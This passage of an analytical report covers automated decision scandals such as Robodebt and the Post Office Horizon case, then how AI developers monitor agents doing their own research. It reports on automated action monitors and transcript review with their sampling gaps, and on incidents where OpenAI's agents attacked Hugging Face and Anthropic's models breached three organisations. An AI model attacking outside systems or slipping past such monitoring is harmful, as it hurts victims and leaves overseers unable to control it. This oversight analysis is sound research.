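The agency later rechecked the fraud findings. In an early batch of 22,427 that the computer had made alone, 93% were wrong. By August 2017 the agency had rechecked 40,195 computer-only findings and reversed about 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. These percentages apply to accusations of fraud, not to all claims, and someone wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

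### Would caseworkers have made the same mistakes?

The case for blaming automation is strongest in Michigan. If the computer's 40,195 findings had been wrong as often as those involving staff, about 17,700 would have been wrong instead of about 34,200. By that estimate, roughly half of these wrong accusations would have happened anyway. However, the cases that staff handled may have differed from the others, and the same software had probably flagged them too. An agency without the software might also have accused far fewer people, so half is more likely to be too high than too low. The job cuts, rather than automation, may explain the lack of review, unless the agency made them because it expected MiDAS to do the work.

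Manual processing would probably have prevented less of the Dutch scandal. Officials reviewed the flagged files, investigators chose some of the families themselves, and the harsh repayment rule would have applied to anyone they caught. Without the model, different families might have been harmed, perhaps fewer of them foreign, although the officials had prejudices of their own. It is unclear how many of the affected families the model had selected. The clearest loss due to automation was that officials did not know why a family had been selected, which the tax administration could have told them without abandoning the model.

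Most of the wrong debts in Australia would not have arisen if Human Services had kept its old rule that staff must get details from the recipient or the employer. Keeping the staff but adopting income averaging, as the department did for a year from July 2015, would have made individual debts wrong about as often as the automated system did. The use of averaging had already increased dramatically during that manual phase. In the three financial years from mid-2017, after staff had regained a role in the calculation, the department still used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts.

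Staff could not have worked as fast as the online system, however. At 20,000 files a year, they would have reviewed about 80,000 in four years, or 7% of the 1.15 million reviews that the three online versions carried out. Human Services could have hired more people, and eventually had to, but their wages would have used up much of the saving that made the scheme attractive. Manual averaging would therefore have been similarly unfair to each person but would probably have affected far fewer people.

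Automation weakened some feedback channels in Robodebt. No officer telephoned the recipient before the system raised a debt, the letters omitted the compliance division's number, and claimants could not see how the system had reached its figure. These losses made it harder to correct individual debts, but they do not explain why the scheme continued for almost three years after January 2017. Staff, claimants, welfare groups and newspapers had all identified the problem by that January, and the tribunal did so in March. Officials and ministers chose not to stop averaging, although they had the information and authority to do so.

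That refusal was partly tied to the software. Cabinet had approved the scheme for savings that depended on keeping staff out of most cases. Admitting that each debt needed evidence from an employer would have meant admitting that most of the money did not exist. A manual scheme with the same budget target would have put similar pressure on officials, but they would have found it much harder to promise such large savings from a process that needed an officer for every file.

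## The Post Office inquiry and audits of reliance on suppliers

The Australian department that designed Robodebt could find out how it calculated a debt, but the British Post Office had to ask another company, Fujitsu, how errors arose in Horizon, the accounting system it introduced in its branches around 2000. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters (who run branches under contract) of stealing, after Horizon made it look as if money was missing. Many more used their savings to cover supposed shortfalls. By the end of September 2026, compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

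Every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster compared that figure with what was there. The Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible for any shortfall, but Horizon did not decide whom to prosecute.

The most detailed findings on who had access to Horizon's data come from *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), in a case that a group of subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. Fraser, the judge, also examined how Horizon worked, but he made no findings on exactly what the Post Office and Fujitsu had known, or when.

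Any account of who knew what is provisional, because a public inquiry is still working on that question. In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away. No further volume appears in the headlines up to 1 December 2026 in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, though those headlines include reports that police were focusing on 15 suspects.

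### Who could see what

| Information | Fujitsu | Post Office | Subpostmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of known faults | Wrote and kept it | Had a contractual right to see it | Could not see it |
| Transaction data | Could see all of it | Had copies in its own systems | Could see branch reports |
| Record of the keys pressed in a branch | Held it | Had to request it from Fujitsu, which charged for requests | Could not get it from Horizon |
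| Whether a software fault caused a shortfall | Could investigate | Relied on Fujitsu | Could not investigate |

Fujitsu's support staff opened a ticket for each reported problem and described known faults in the Known Error Log. When the subpostmasters' lawyers asked for this log in 2016, the Post Office's lawyers replied that it was not relevant, if it existed, but later accepted that it did. In 2017 the Post Office told the court that the log belonged to Fujitsu, was outside the Post Office's control and contained nothing that could affect a branch's accounts. Its barrister gave a printer that works only if you kick it on the left-hand side as an example of the kind of problem the log recorded.

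The court let both sides' computer experts inspect the log, and they considered it highly relevant. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu gave the Post Office, and its opponents' experts and lawyers, access to Fujitsu's records for court cases. Fraser thought this clause had probably been in the contract since 2006. After the trial, the Post Office conceded that it would no longer claim the log was outside its control. About 5,000 more entries then emerged. Fujitsu had previously told the Post Office that it had not kept them.

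The Post Office had a right to inspect its supplier's records, but when it described those records to a court, it repeated what the supplier had told it. An audit right is of little use if nobody in the organisation reads the records or knows enough to question the supplier's description of them.

The Post Office could look up transactions in its own systems, but only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys someone had pressed in the branch. Fujitsu charged for requests for this data. This may have discouraged investigation, because the Post Office would have had to pay for evidence that might show it was wrong to demand money from a subpostmaster.

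The Post Office and Fujitsu could both read branch data remotely. Fujitsu staff could also change it, and the court found that they could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office publicly denied this in 2015, although the accountancy firm Deloitte had reported to it on Fujitsu's access in 2014. Until about 2017, Fujitsu lacked proper records of how its staff used their most powerful access rights, so a subpostmaster who suspected a remote change would have struggled to prove it.

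### Repairing the account but not the software

A fault that affected only 15 branches is the most useful example of the Post Office's dependence. After Fujitsu changed how Horizon archived data in 2011, some records from late 2010 remained in a table used for branch accounts. When the same accounting period came round a year later, Horizon added the old amounts to the new accounts and prompted subpostmasters to make good the wrong sums.

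The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them to the Post Office. It could see the problem in its own system and wrote off the amounts, but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The fault returned the next year. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu found the cause within three days.

The Post Office lost about a year because the people who noticed the error could not diagnose it and did not ask those who could. Repairing the accounts also removed the pressure to ask, because the two subpostmasters who had complained had no reason to continue.

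Another fault lasted longer because it looked like a user's mistake. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington moved £8,000 from her main branch to a smaller one she also ran. Horizon recorded the money arriving four times, so her accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. Fraser considered her lucky because she controlled both branches.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 cases at 88 branches since 2010. Its presentation showed only one call to its support centre about the fault, the one in 2015. The Post Office said it had put the financial effects right, usually by issuing corrections to branch accounts, but Fraser did not establish whether it had done so in every case. Fujitsu made the search years late because nobody had thought to look for the pattern.

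### How rare faults can explain many shortfalls

Horizon had produced more than three million sets of monthly accounts, and the Post Office often stressed how few subpostmasters were suing. That was a weak defence, because a system can produce correct accounts almost every time and still cause a large share of the shortfalls.

Suppose software faults create a false shortfall in 1 in 10,000 accounts, and a subpostmaster steals in another 1 in 10,000. Out of three million accounts, that makes 300 false shortfalls and 300 thefts. The share of these shortfalls that the software caused is:

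300 ÷ (300 + 300) = 50%

Even if Horizon created false shortfalls in only one account in 10,000, a prosecutor who assumed that every shortfall was theft would be wrong half the time if theft were equally rare. Honest counting mistakes would make theft an even less likely explanation.

Nobody could calculate the real share of reported problems that were software faults, because Fujitsu kept no reliable central record of them. The Post Office issued over 100,000 corrections in many of the years in dispute, but a correction could also fix a typing error. The Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 faults with lasting effects on branch accounts, and Fraser found more.

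Experts for both sides agreed that Horizon had become relatively robust by 2019, partly because the Post Office had found faults while the system was in use and fixed them. The organisation could correct its software yet fail to revisit what it had done to people who relied on earlier versions.

### What the Post Office did not know and what it withheld

Some of the Post Office's failures came from a real lack of knowledge. Its IT department either could not or did not investigate the causes of shortfalls, and the experts agreed that it relied on Fujitsu to diagnose them. Fraser said that what Fujitsu told it about the Known Error Log was not "remotely accurate".

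The Post Office could have reduced that ignorance by asking for more information. In an earlier judgment in the same case, made available by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the court considered a Mrs Stubbs's claim that the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation of her shortfalls. On the evidence at trial, the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

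The Post Office also kept quiet about faults it knew about. It argued in court that telling subpostmasters about the Dalmellington fault would have been unnecessary and inappropriate. In 2004, a subpostmaster reported that Horizon had counted a transfer twice, leaving a discrepancy of £22,290. He received a correction two months later, but nothing suggests that anyone told him software was the cause. A subpostmaster who does not know that the system has made such an error before is less likely to suspect the system next time.

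Notes from 2010 about another fault are more serious. They record a concern that, if the fault became widely known, it could affect legal cases in which the reliability of Horizon's data was at issue. They also show that the Post Office knew about the fault at the time, because it had asked Fujitsu why the company had taken so long to react to a problem that began in May. Fraser could see no proper explanation for keeping the fault secret.

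If the Post Office had employed more people who understood Horizon, it could have diagnosed faults sooner and challenged Fujitsu's account of the log. But it might not have allowed them to tell defendants about the faults. The officials who ignored warnings about Robodebt also had plenty of experts around them.

An older program, Capture, is also evidence that the supplier was not to blame for everything. The Post Office developed Capture itself in the 1990s, and the government is now compensating subpostmasters harmed by its faults too. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon. If the investigation finds similar prosecutions based on in-house programs, the Post Office's readiness to believe its records over its subpostmasters will look like a more important cause than its dependence on Fujitsu.

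### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required proof that the computer was operating properly. Computer Weekly reports that Parliament removed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the presumption.

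The presumption is hard to challenge when the prosecutor's supplier holds the evidence of faults. A subpostmaster needed to show that Horizon might have gone wrong, but the best evidence was in Fujitsu's log. The Post Office's lawyers refused to hand over the log in 2016, partly because the claimants had not identified any facts that showed Horizon was defective. That was a civil case, but a criminal defendant could also be refused the log for not identifying a fault, even though they needed the log to identify one.

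Abolishing the presumption might not have prevented the convictions. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and the log would have given defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption. Under the old rule, the Post Office could have called a Fujitsu employee to testify that Horizon worked. A new rule would help more if it also required prosecutors to find and hand over a system's records of known faults.

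In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the law on digital evidence. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, said that accepting such evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

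That distinction may be hard to apply to a system like Horizon. Software clearly generated the balance that a subpostmaster supposedly owed, but the Dalmellington fault was in the recording, because Horizon recorded one delivery of cash four times. If courts treated such entries as mere records, they might keep presuming that the part of the system that failed had worked.

Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, told the ministry the presumption was increasingly unfit. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long called for reform, proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would update regularly. Fraser has cautioned that the present rules have no simple replacement.

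The ministry's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. Its page shows no government response, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

### Leaving a supplier

By 2017 the Post Office had said in its own risk assessment that its version of Horizon was at the end of its life. That year it moved to a newer version, which also used Fujitsu software. LBC reports that the Post Office has since chosen Accenture and One View Commerce to eventually replace Fujitsu, but has also extended its Fujitsu contract to the end of March 2027. An organisation can therefore remain dependent on a supplier long after losing confidence in it.

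Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider is expensive because the customer may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large amounts of data, replace the services that check users' identities and retrain staff. Tran also examines indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and finds that they largely do not measure customers' practical ability to switch providers.

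An organisation could assess its own dependence on a supplier by having a second supplier run a small part of the service for a month, then recording the cost and the number of questions that only the first supplier could answer. A termination clause in the contract does not provide that information.

### How common is dependence on suppliers?

Several official audits have covered part of this question by examining whether public bodies know which systems they use. Public bodies need to know this before they can check what those systems do.

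For *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) collected information from 70 Dutch government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the systems performed as expected. The 35% figure is closer to the Post Office's problem, because the staff who run a system may understand it well even if it is missing from a public register.

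The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, examined 23 federal agencies in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but the lists from 15 of those 20 contained gaps or errors.

In a 2021 study of facial recognition, the same office surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used systems owned by others, such as state police forces or private companies, in criminal investigations. Thirteen of those 14 did not track which systems their employees used. One agency first told the auditors that its employees used no such systems, then polled its staff and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

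Britain's register has also been short. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records under the government's algorithm transparency standard by January 2025. The number may have risen since.

There is less evidence on switching. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office looked at six American agencies that were moving software to the cloud. Officials at five of them said that restrictive licences had raised their costs or limited their choice of provider. Six agencies are too few to estimate how common this is across government, but their experience shows that licence terms can make switching harder even when the technology is not an obstacle.

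None of these figures shows how many public bodies have the right to inspect a supplier's error records, or how many have ever used it. The Horizon case suggests that auditors should keep a separate count of the bodies that have used it. They could ask each body when its staff last read the supplier's fault log, and for an example of something they questioned as a result.

### Why a skills shortage does not prove that automation caused it

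The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that responded, 37% had deployed AI and 70% described skills as a barrier to adopting it. The second figure concerns obstacles to adoption and is not evidence that automation has caused public bodies to lose expertise.

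The two percentages point to a different explanation for many of them. About 61 bodies reported a skills barrier, but only about 32 had deployed any AI. Even if all 32 were among the 61, the number that reported the barrier without having deployed AI would be at least:

61 − 32 = 29

AI could not have eroded skills at those 29 bodies by taking over work there, because they were not yet using it. Older software might have done so, but the question was about the skills needed to adopt AI. A benefits office can have experienced caseworkers who know how to decide a claim but no data scientists, or the reverse.

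Pay is another likely cause. The Public Accounts Committee reported that about half the digital and data jobs advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, and raised concerns about uncompetitive salaries. An employer that cannot match private firms' salaries will be short of specialists whether or not it automates its work.

The shortage may also come before the dependence. A department with few programmers has more reason to hire a supplier, and once the supplier does the work, the department has less reason to recruit programmers. A survey at one point in time cannot show which came first. The Post Office may never have understood Horizon, because another company designed and ran the system from the beginning. Staff at the accounting firm AccComp, by contrast, had once done the work by hand.

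To separate the effect of automation from those of outsourcing and job cuts, researchers would need the same kinds of comparison as for the benefits office. They should also test knowledge of the decisions separately from technical skills, for instance by asking staff to explain the result of a disputed case without the supplier's help.

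## What AI companies report about work their own models now do

AI developers build the systems they depend on and employ many of the people who understand them best, so unlike the Post Office they do not need to ask a supplier what went wrong. If any organisation can hand its work to software and still understand its own behaviour, an AI developer should be able to. Most of what outsiders know about how developers use their own models comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

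### How much Anthropic has delegated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (added to the shared version of a program) in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The 80% is the share of merged lines of code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic thinks 80% is conservative, because its tracing has gaps and people did not write all the remaining lines by hand. Definitions like these have caused disputes before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of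 code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cast doubt on whether this was true even at Anthropic.

A count of lines of code also doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer who specifies a change in detail and asks Claude to type it delegates much less than one who asks Claude to find out why a program keeps crashing.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to this. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%,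 and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a supervisor at AL4 has to correct and approve the work but does not have to understand it. The paper also cites a post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on the stages companies go through as they adopt AI. Cherny places Anthropic at a stage where people manage by exception, the practice Argyris criticised, and thinks the company is moving towards a stage where Claude starts most of the agents.

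The volume of agent activity helps explain why Anthropic would want to automate its monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

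Reading fifty transcripts may be enough if the software ranks them all well, but staff would have to read some lower-ranked ones to find out. If they read 300 lower-ranked transcripts, chosen at random, and found no serious problem, as many as 1% of all the lower-ranked transcripts, or about 1,000 a week, could still have one.

OpenAI has published comparable figures. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues consider this rate the closest either company's figures come to measuring human understanding, but a person who doesn't understand the code can still step in because the output looks wrong. A falling rate would also be hard to interpret, because the agents might be making fewer mistakes or people might be checking their work less.

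Some staff say they look at the work less. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Another said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, which created "a little mutual awareness", but that they now ask less because Claude is faster. In the benefits office, a caseworker solved the porter's case by asking the colleague at the next desk.

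These are the impressions of a few people, who may have spoken up because their experience was unusual. But they describe the loss of particular feedback channels, which neither company's statistics measure.

### When Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic notes that it used its own Claude models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure, its estimate of how much it depends on those models. The company based the measure on internal records, including Slack messages.

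The figure still has some value, because a constant bias among the raters can't explain most of the rise. If they had always exaggerated Claude's role, they would have found it leading more than 1% of the work in February.

A growing bias in the ratings could explain some of the increase. The difference between collaborating and leading depends on how closely a person directs the work, and Slack messages may not show this. If an engineer who used to discuss each step with colleagues now works through the steps privately with Claude, the messages will show less human direction than there was. If by August the raters were classing one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the true share of led work would be about 19%, not 26%. The raters could also be making the opposite mistake, in which case 26% would be too low.

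Models tend to make the same errors as the models whose work they rate, so asking a second copy of Claude would not settle whether Claude's ratings are accurate. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and ask the engineers involved how much of the work they had directed. It could then publish how often the people's ratings agreed with Claude's.

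Researchers at Anthropic picked 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had made a bad decision. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model, Mythos Preview, was judged better 64% of the time. Because the researchers had deliberately chosen bad human decisions, they repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. In that test, the models were judged better only about 20% of the time.

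The second result shows that the judge did not favour Claude regardless of the facts, but the judge may still overlook the same weaknesses as the models it is judging. Anthropic also used a Claude judge for its finding that Claude Code succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Staff members' own estimates may also be inaccurate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

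An earlier company report relied on an even smaller survey. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, because its best model at the time could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

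METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the size of the survey and the framing of the questions, and noted that AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automated any job. The company was willing to have its assessment of itself examined, and an outside organisation found a weakness in it, though the review does not show that the risk was high.

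### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of delegation come from a company that uses AI but doesn't build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The firm supplied its records but took no part in the analysis.

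The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

AI use probably caused part of this increase. Developers started using the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after starting, relative to developers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other methods also gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

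The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests a person commented on in review | 39% | 21% |
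| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were about 3,100 at the end. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to about 990. People also reviewed more in total than before, and the number of reviews with written comments rose from about 390 to 650, but reviewers could not read everything.

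Open-source projects show similar signs. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than a project's core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. Bodkin and colleagues also found that as output grew in leading open-source AI projects, the number of human review comments per line of code fell. This is weaker evidence, because a long, repetitive change may need no more comments than a short one.

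### Two readings of a flat revert rate

The firm's simplest measures suggest that the quality of the code held up. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because those changes caused trouble, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%.

On a reassuring reading, AI writes code about as well as the developers did, and automated reviewers catch the faults that people used to catch. Anthropic has some evidence for the second claim. When it ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its own code, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had let through. Reviewers at Anthropic also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on similar changes by the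 same author, so they were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

However, somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. The revert rate therefore has the same problem as the appeal rate in the benefits office:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that staff revert

Suppose that 4% of changes used to have a fault, developers noticed half of them and they reverted half of those they noticed. The revert rate would be 1%. If 8% of changes now have a fault but developers notice only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%:

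8% × 25% × 50% = 1%

The last term in the formula could also have changed. If AI makes repairs quick to write, developers may now repair faulty changes they would once have undone. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than all pull requests, by 2.6 times compared with 1.8. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. That check would miss fixes by other people and faults found later.

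Even if the fault rate has stayed constant, the firm's customers would experience three times as many faults, because there are three times as many changes.

The data rule out a sudden collapse in quality but don't show which of the two readings is right. The firm could get closer to an answer by having experienced engineers review a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026, without telling them which year each change came from. It could also record how long each fault went unnoticed. If faults now go unnoticed for longer, the firm has become worse at the first step of self-correction, whatever its revert rate.

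He and colleagues also did not test how well the developers understood their own code. The experiments on programmers' learning suggest that they may have understood it less well, but the firm's engineers were experienced and had months to learn.

### Who noticed first

AI developers' own agents caused several serious incidents in 2026, and the dates of two of them allow a rough comparison. The first involved the AI start-up Hugging Face, and its dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. In the second, which Anadolu Agency reported in July, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during faulty security tests.

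| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the tests that led to Anthropic's breaches |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the three breaches |
| 26 August | METR publishes an investigation of the Hugging Face attack |

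The victim of the July attack disclosed it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic made its disclosure more than three months after the earliest tests. The company may have known for some time before it told the public, so that period is an upper limit on how long it took to notice.

These delays do not by themselves show that people had come to depend on AI and stopped reading what their agents do. Anthropic's tests were set up wrongly, which is an ordinary human mistake. Security tests may have had little supervision even before agents could do any harm. Companies also often learn from outsiders about misconduct by their human employees. To blame dependence, an investigator would need to show that someone used to watch this kind of activity, that the company ended this monitoring because it trusted its software, and that the person would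 have noticed the problem in time.

The incidents also show that automated work has the advantage of leaving records. In the Hugging Face case, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It could do this because the exchanges had survived, whereas an investigator reconstructing what 700 people had said to one another would have to rely mostly on their memories. Stored logs make an error easier to explain, but they help people notice it only if someone, or some reliable software, is reading them at the time.

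Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and that it disclosed six cases. As with Ford's recalls, such reports can include only what the company detects, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that the agents are behaving worse. It would help to know who noticed each case first and how long that took.

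### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI developers to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own staff.

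Embedding evaluators was still a plan on 17 September, and Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October, describe commitments by both companies, not evaluators already at work. The nearest precedents are METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In both, outsiders examined something that had already happened, whereas an embedded evaluator could ask questions while the work was still going on.

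Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" whose questions embedded evaluators could also ask. Auditors pick a piece of research and meet the people responsible for it, giving them too little notice to learn the material first. The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, without using AI to produce the answers. If nobody on the team can answer an important question, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show they understand it.

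A small number of audits would be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit and the auditors choose projects at random, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. To find rare failures, auditors would do better to pick projects that show signs of trouble, such as large changes that no person commented on.

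Nobody has reported trying such an audit at an AI company, so its costs and effects are unknown. The audit also tests only whether staff understand their work. The officials who ran Robodebt understood income averaging, and several knew what was wrong with it. An evaluator with full access could also help when staff know about a fault that goes uncorrected, but only if the contract lets the evaluator publish what staff say and the company has to respond. The simplest test of the new arrangement will be a public list of the evaluators' objections, with the date and nature of each change that followed.

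## Evidence that automation can help, and tests of safeguards

An evaluator inside an AI company can rerun an old decision and see whether it comes out the same, which nobody could do in the old benefits office. The best case for automation rests on this ability, because software can give an organisation better ways of finding its errors than it had when people made the decisions.

### Logging, replaying and testing decisions

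If the benefits office stores the data for every claim and the version of the software that decided it, an analyst can look up which condition stopped the porter's supplement. She can replay last year's claims under an amended arrears rule and list everyone whose payment would change. She can also change a single fact, such as the claimant's sex, and see whether the decision changes.

None of this works well with a caseworker. If she sees a claim again, she may remember her first decision, and she may give reasons she thought of afterwards. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describe another way to test people, in which researchers invent two patients who differ only in a name that suggests their ethnicity and compare the treatments that health professionals recommend. That takes many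 professionals, whereas a program can answer both versions of a case in seconds.

A replay shows what the software would decide, which may not be the right decision. The replay also uses only the facts the office recorded, so it cannot pick out arrears that the payroll feed does not identify. With a language model, the analyst may have to run each claim several times because its answers can vary.

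### Judges' bail decisions

Software can also reveal people's mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decided whether to jail defendants before trial. The risk that state law told judges to consider was failure to appear in court, which the researchers count as "crime". They trained the algorithm to predict this failure, using records of about 758,000 defendants.

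They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. With the same number of people jailed, crime fell by up to 24.7%. The courts could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any rise in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Their results are still simulated, because no court ran the policy. But they found that judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, a pattern that a court would struggle to see by reviewing one case at a time.

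Judges who use an algorithm can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a court could try to find out what they notice.

An algorithm can also change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 50% more common in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges having some protection if they follow a recommendation and the defendant then commits a violent crime. That may make judges less afraid to release people, but it could also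 give them less reason to examine what went wrong.

### The healthcare algorithm

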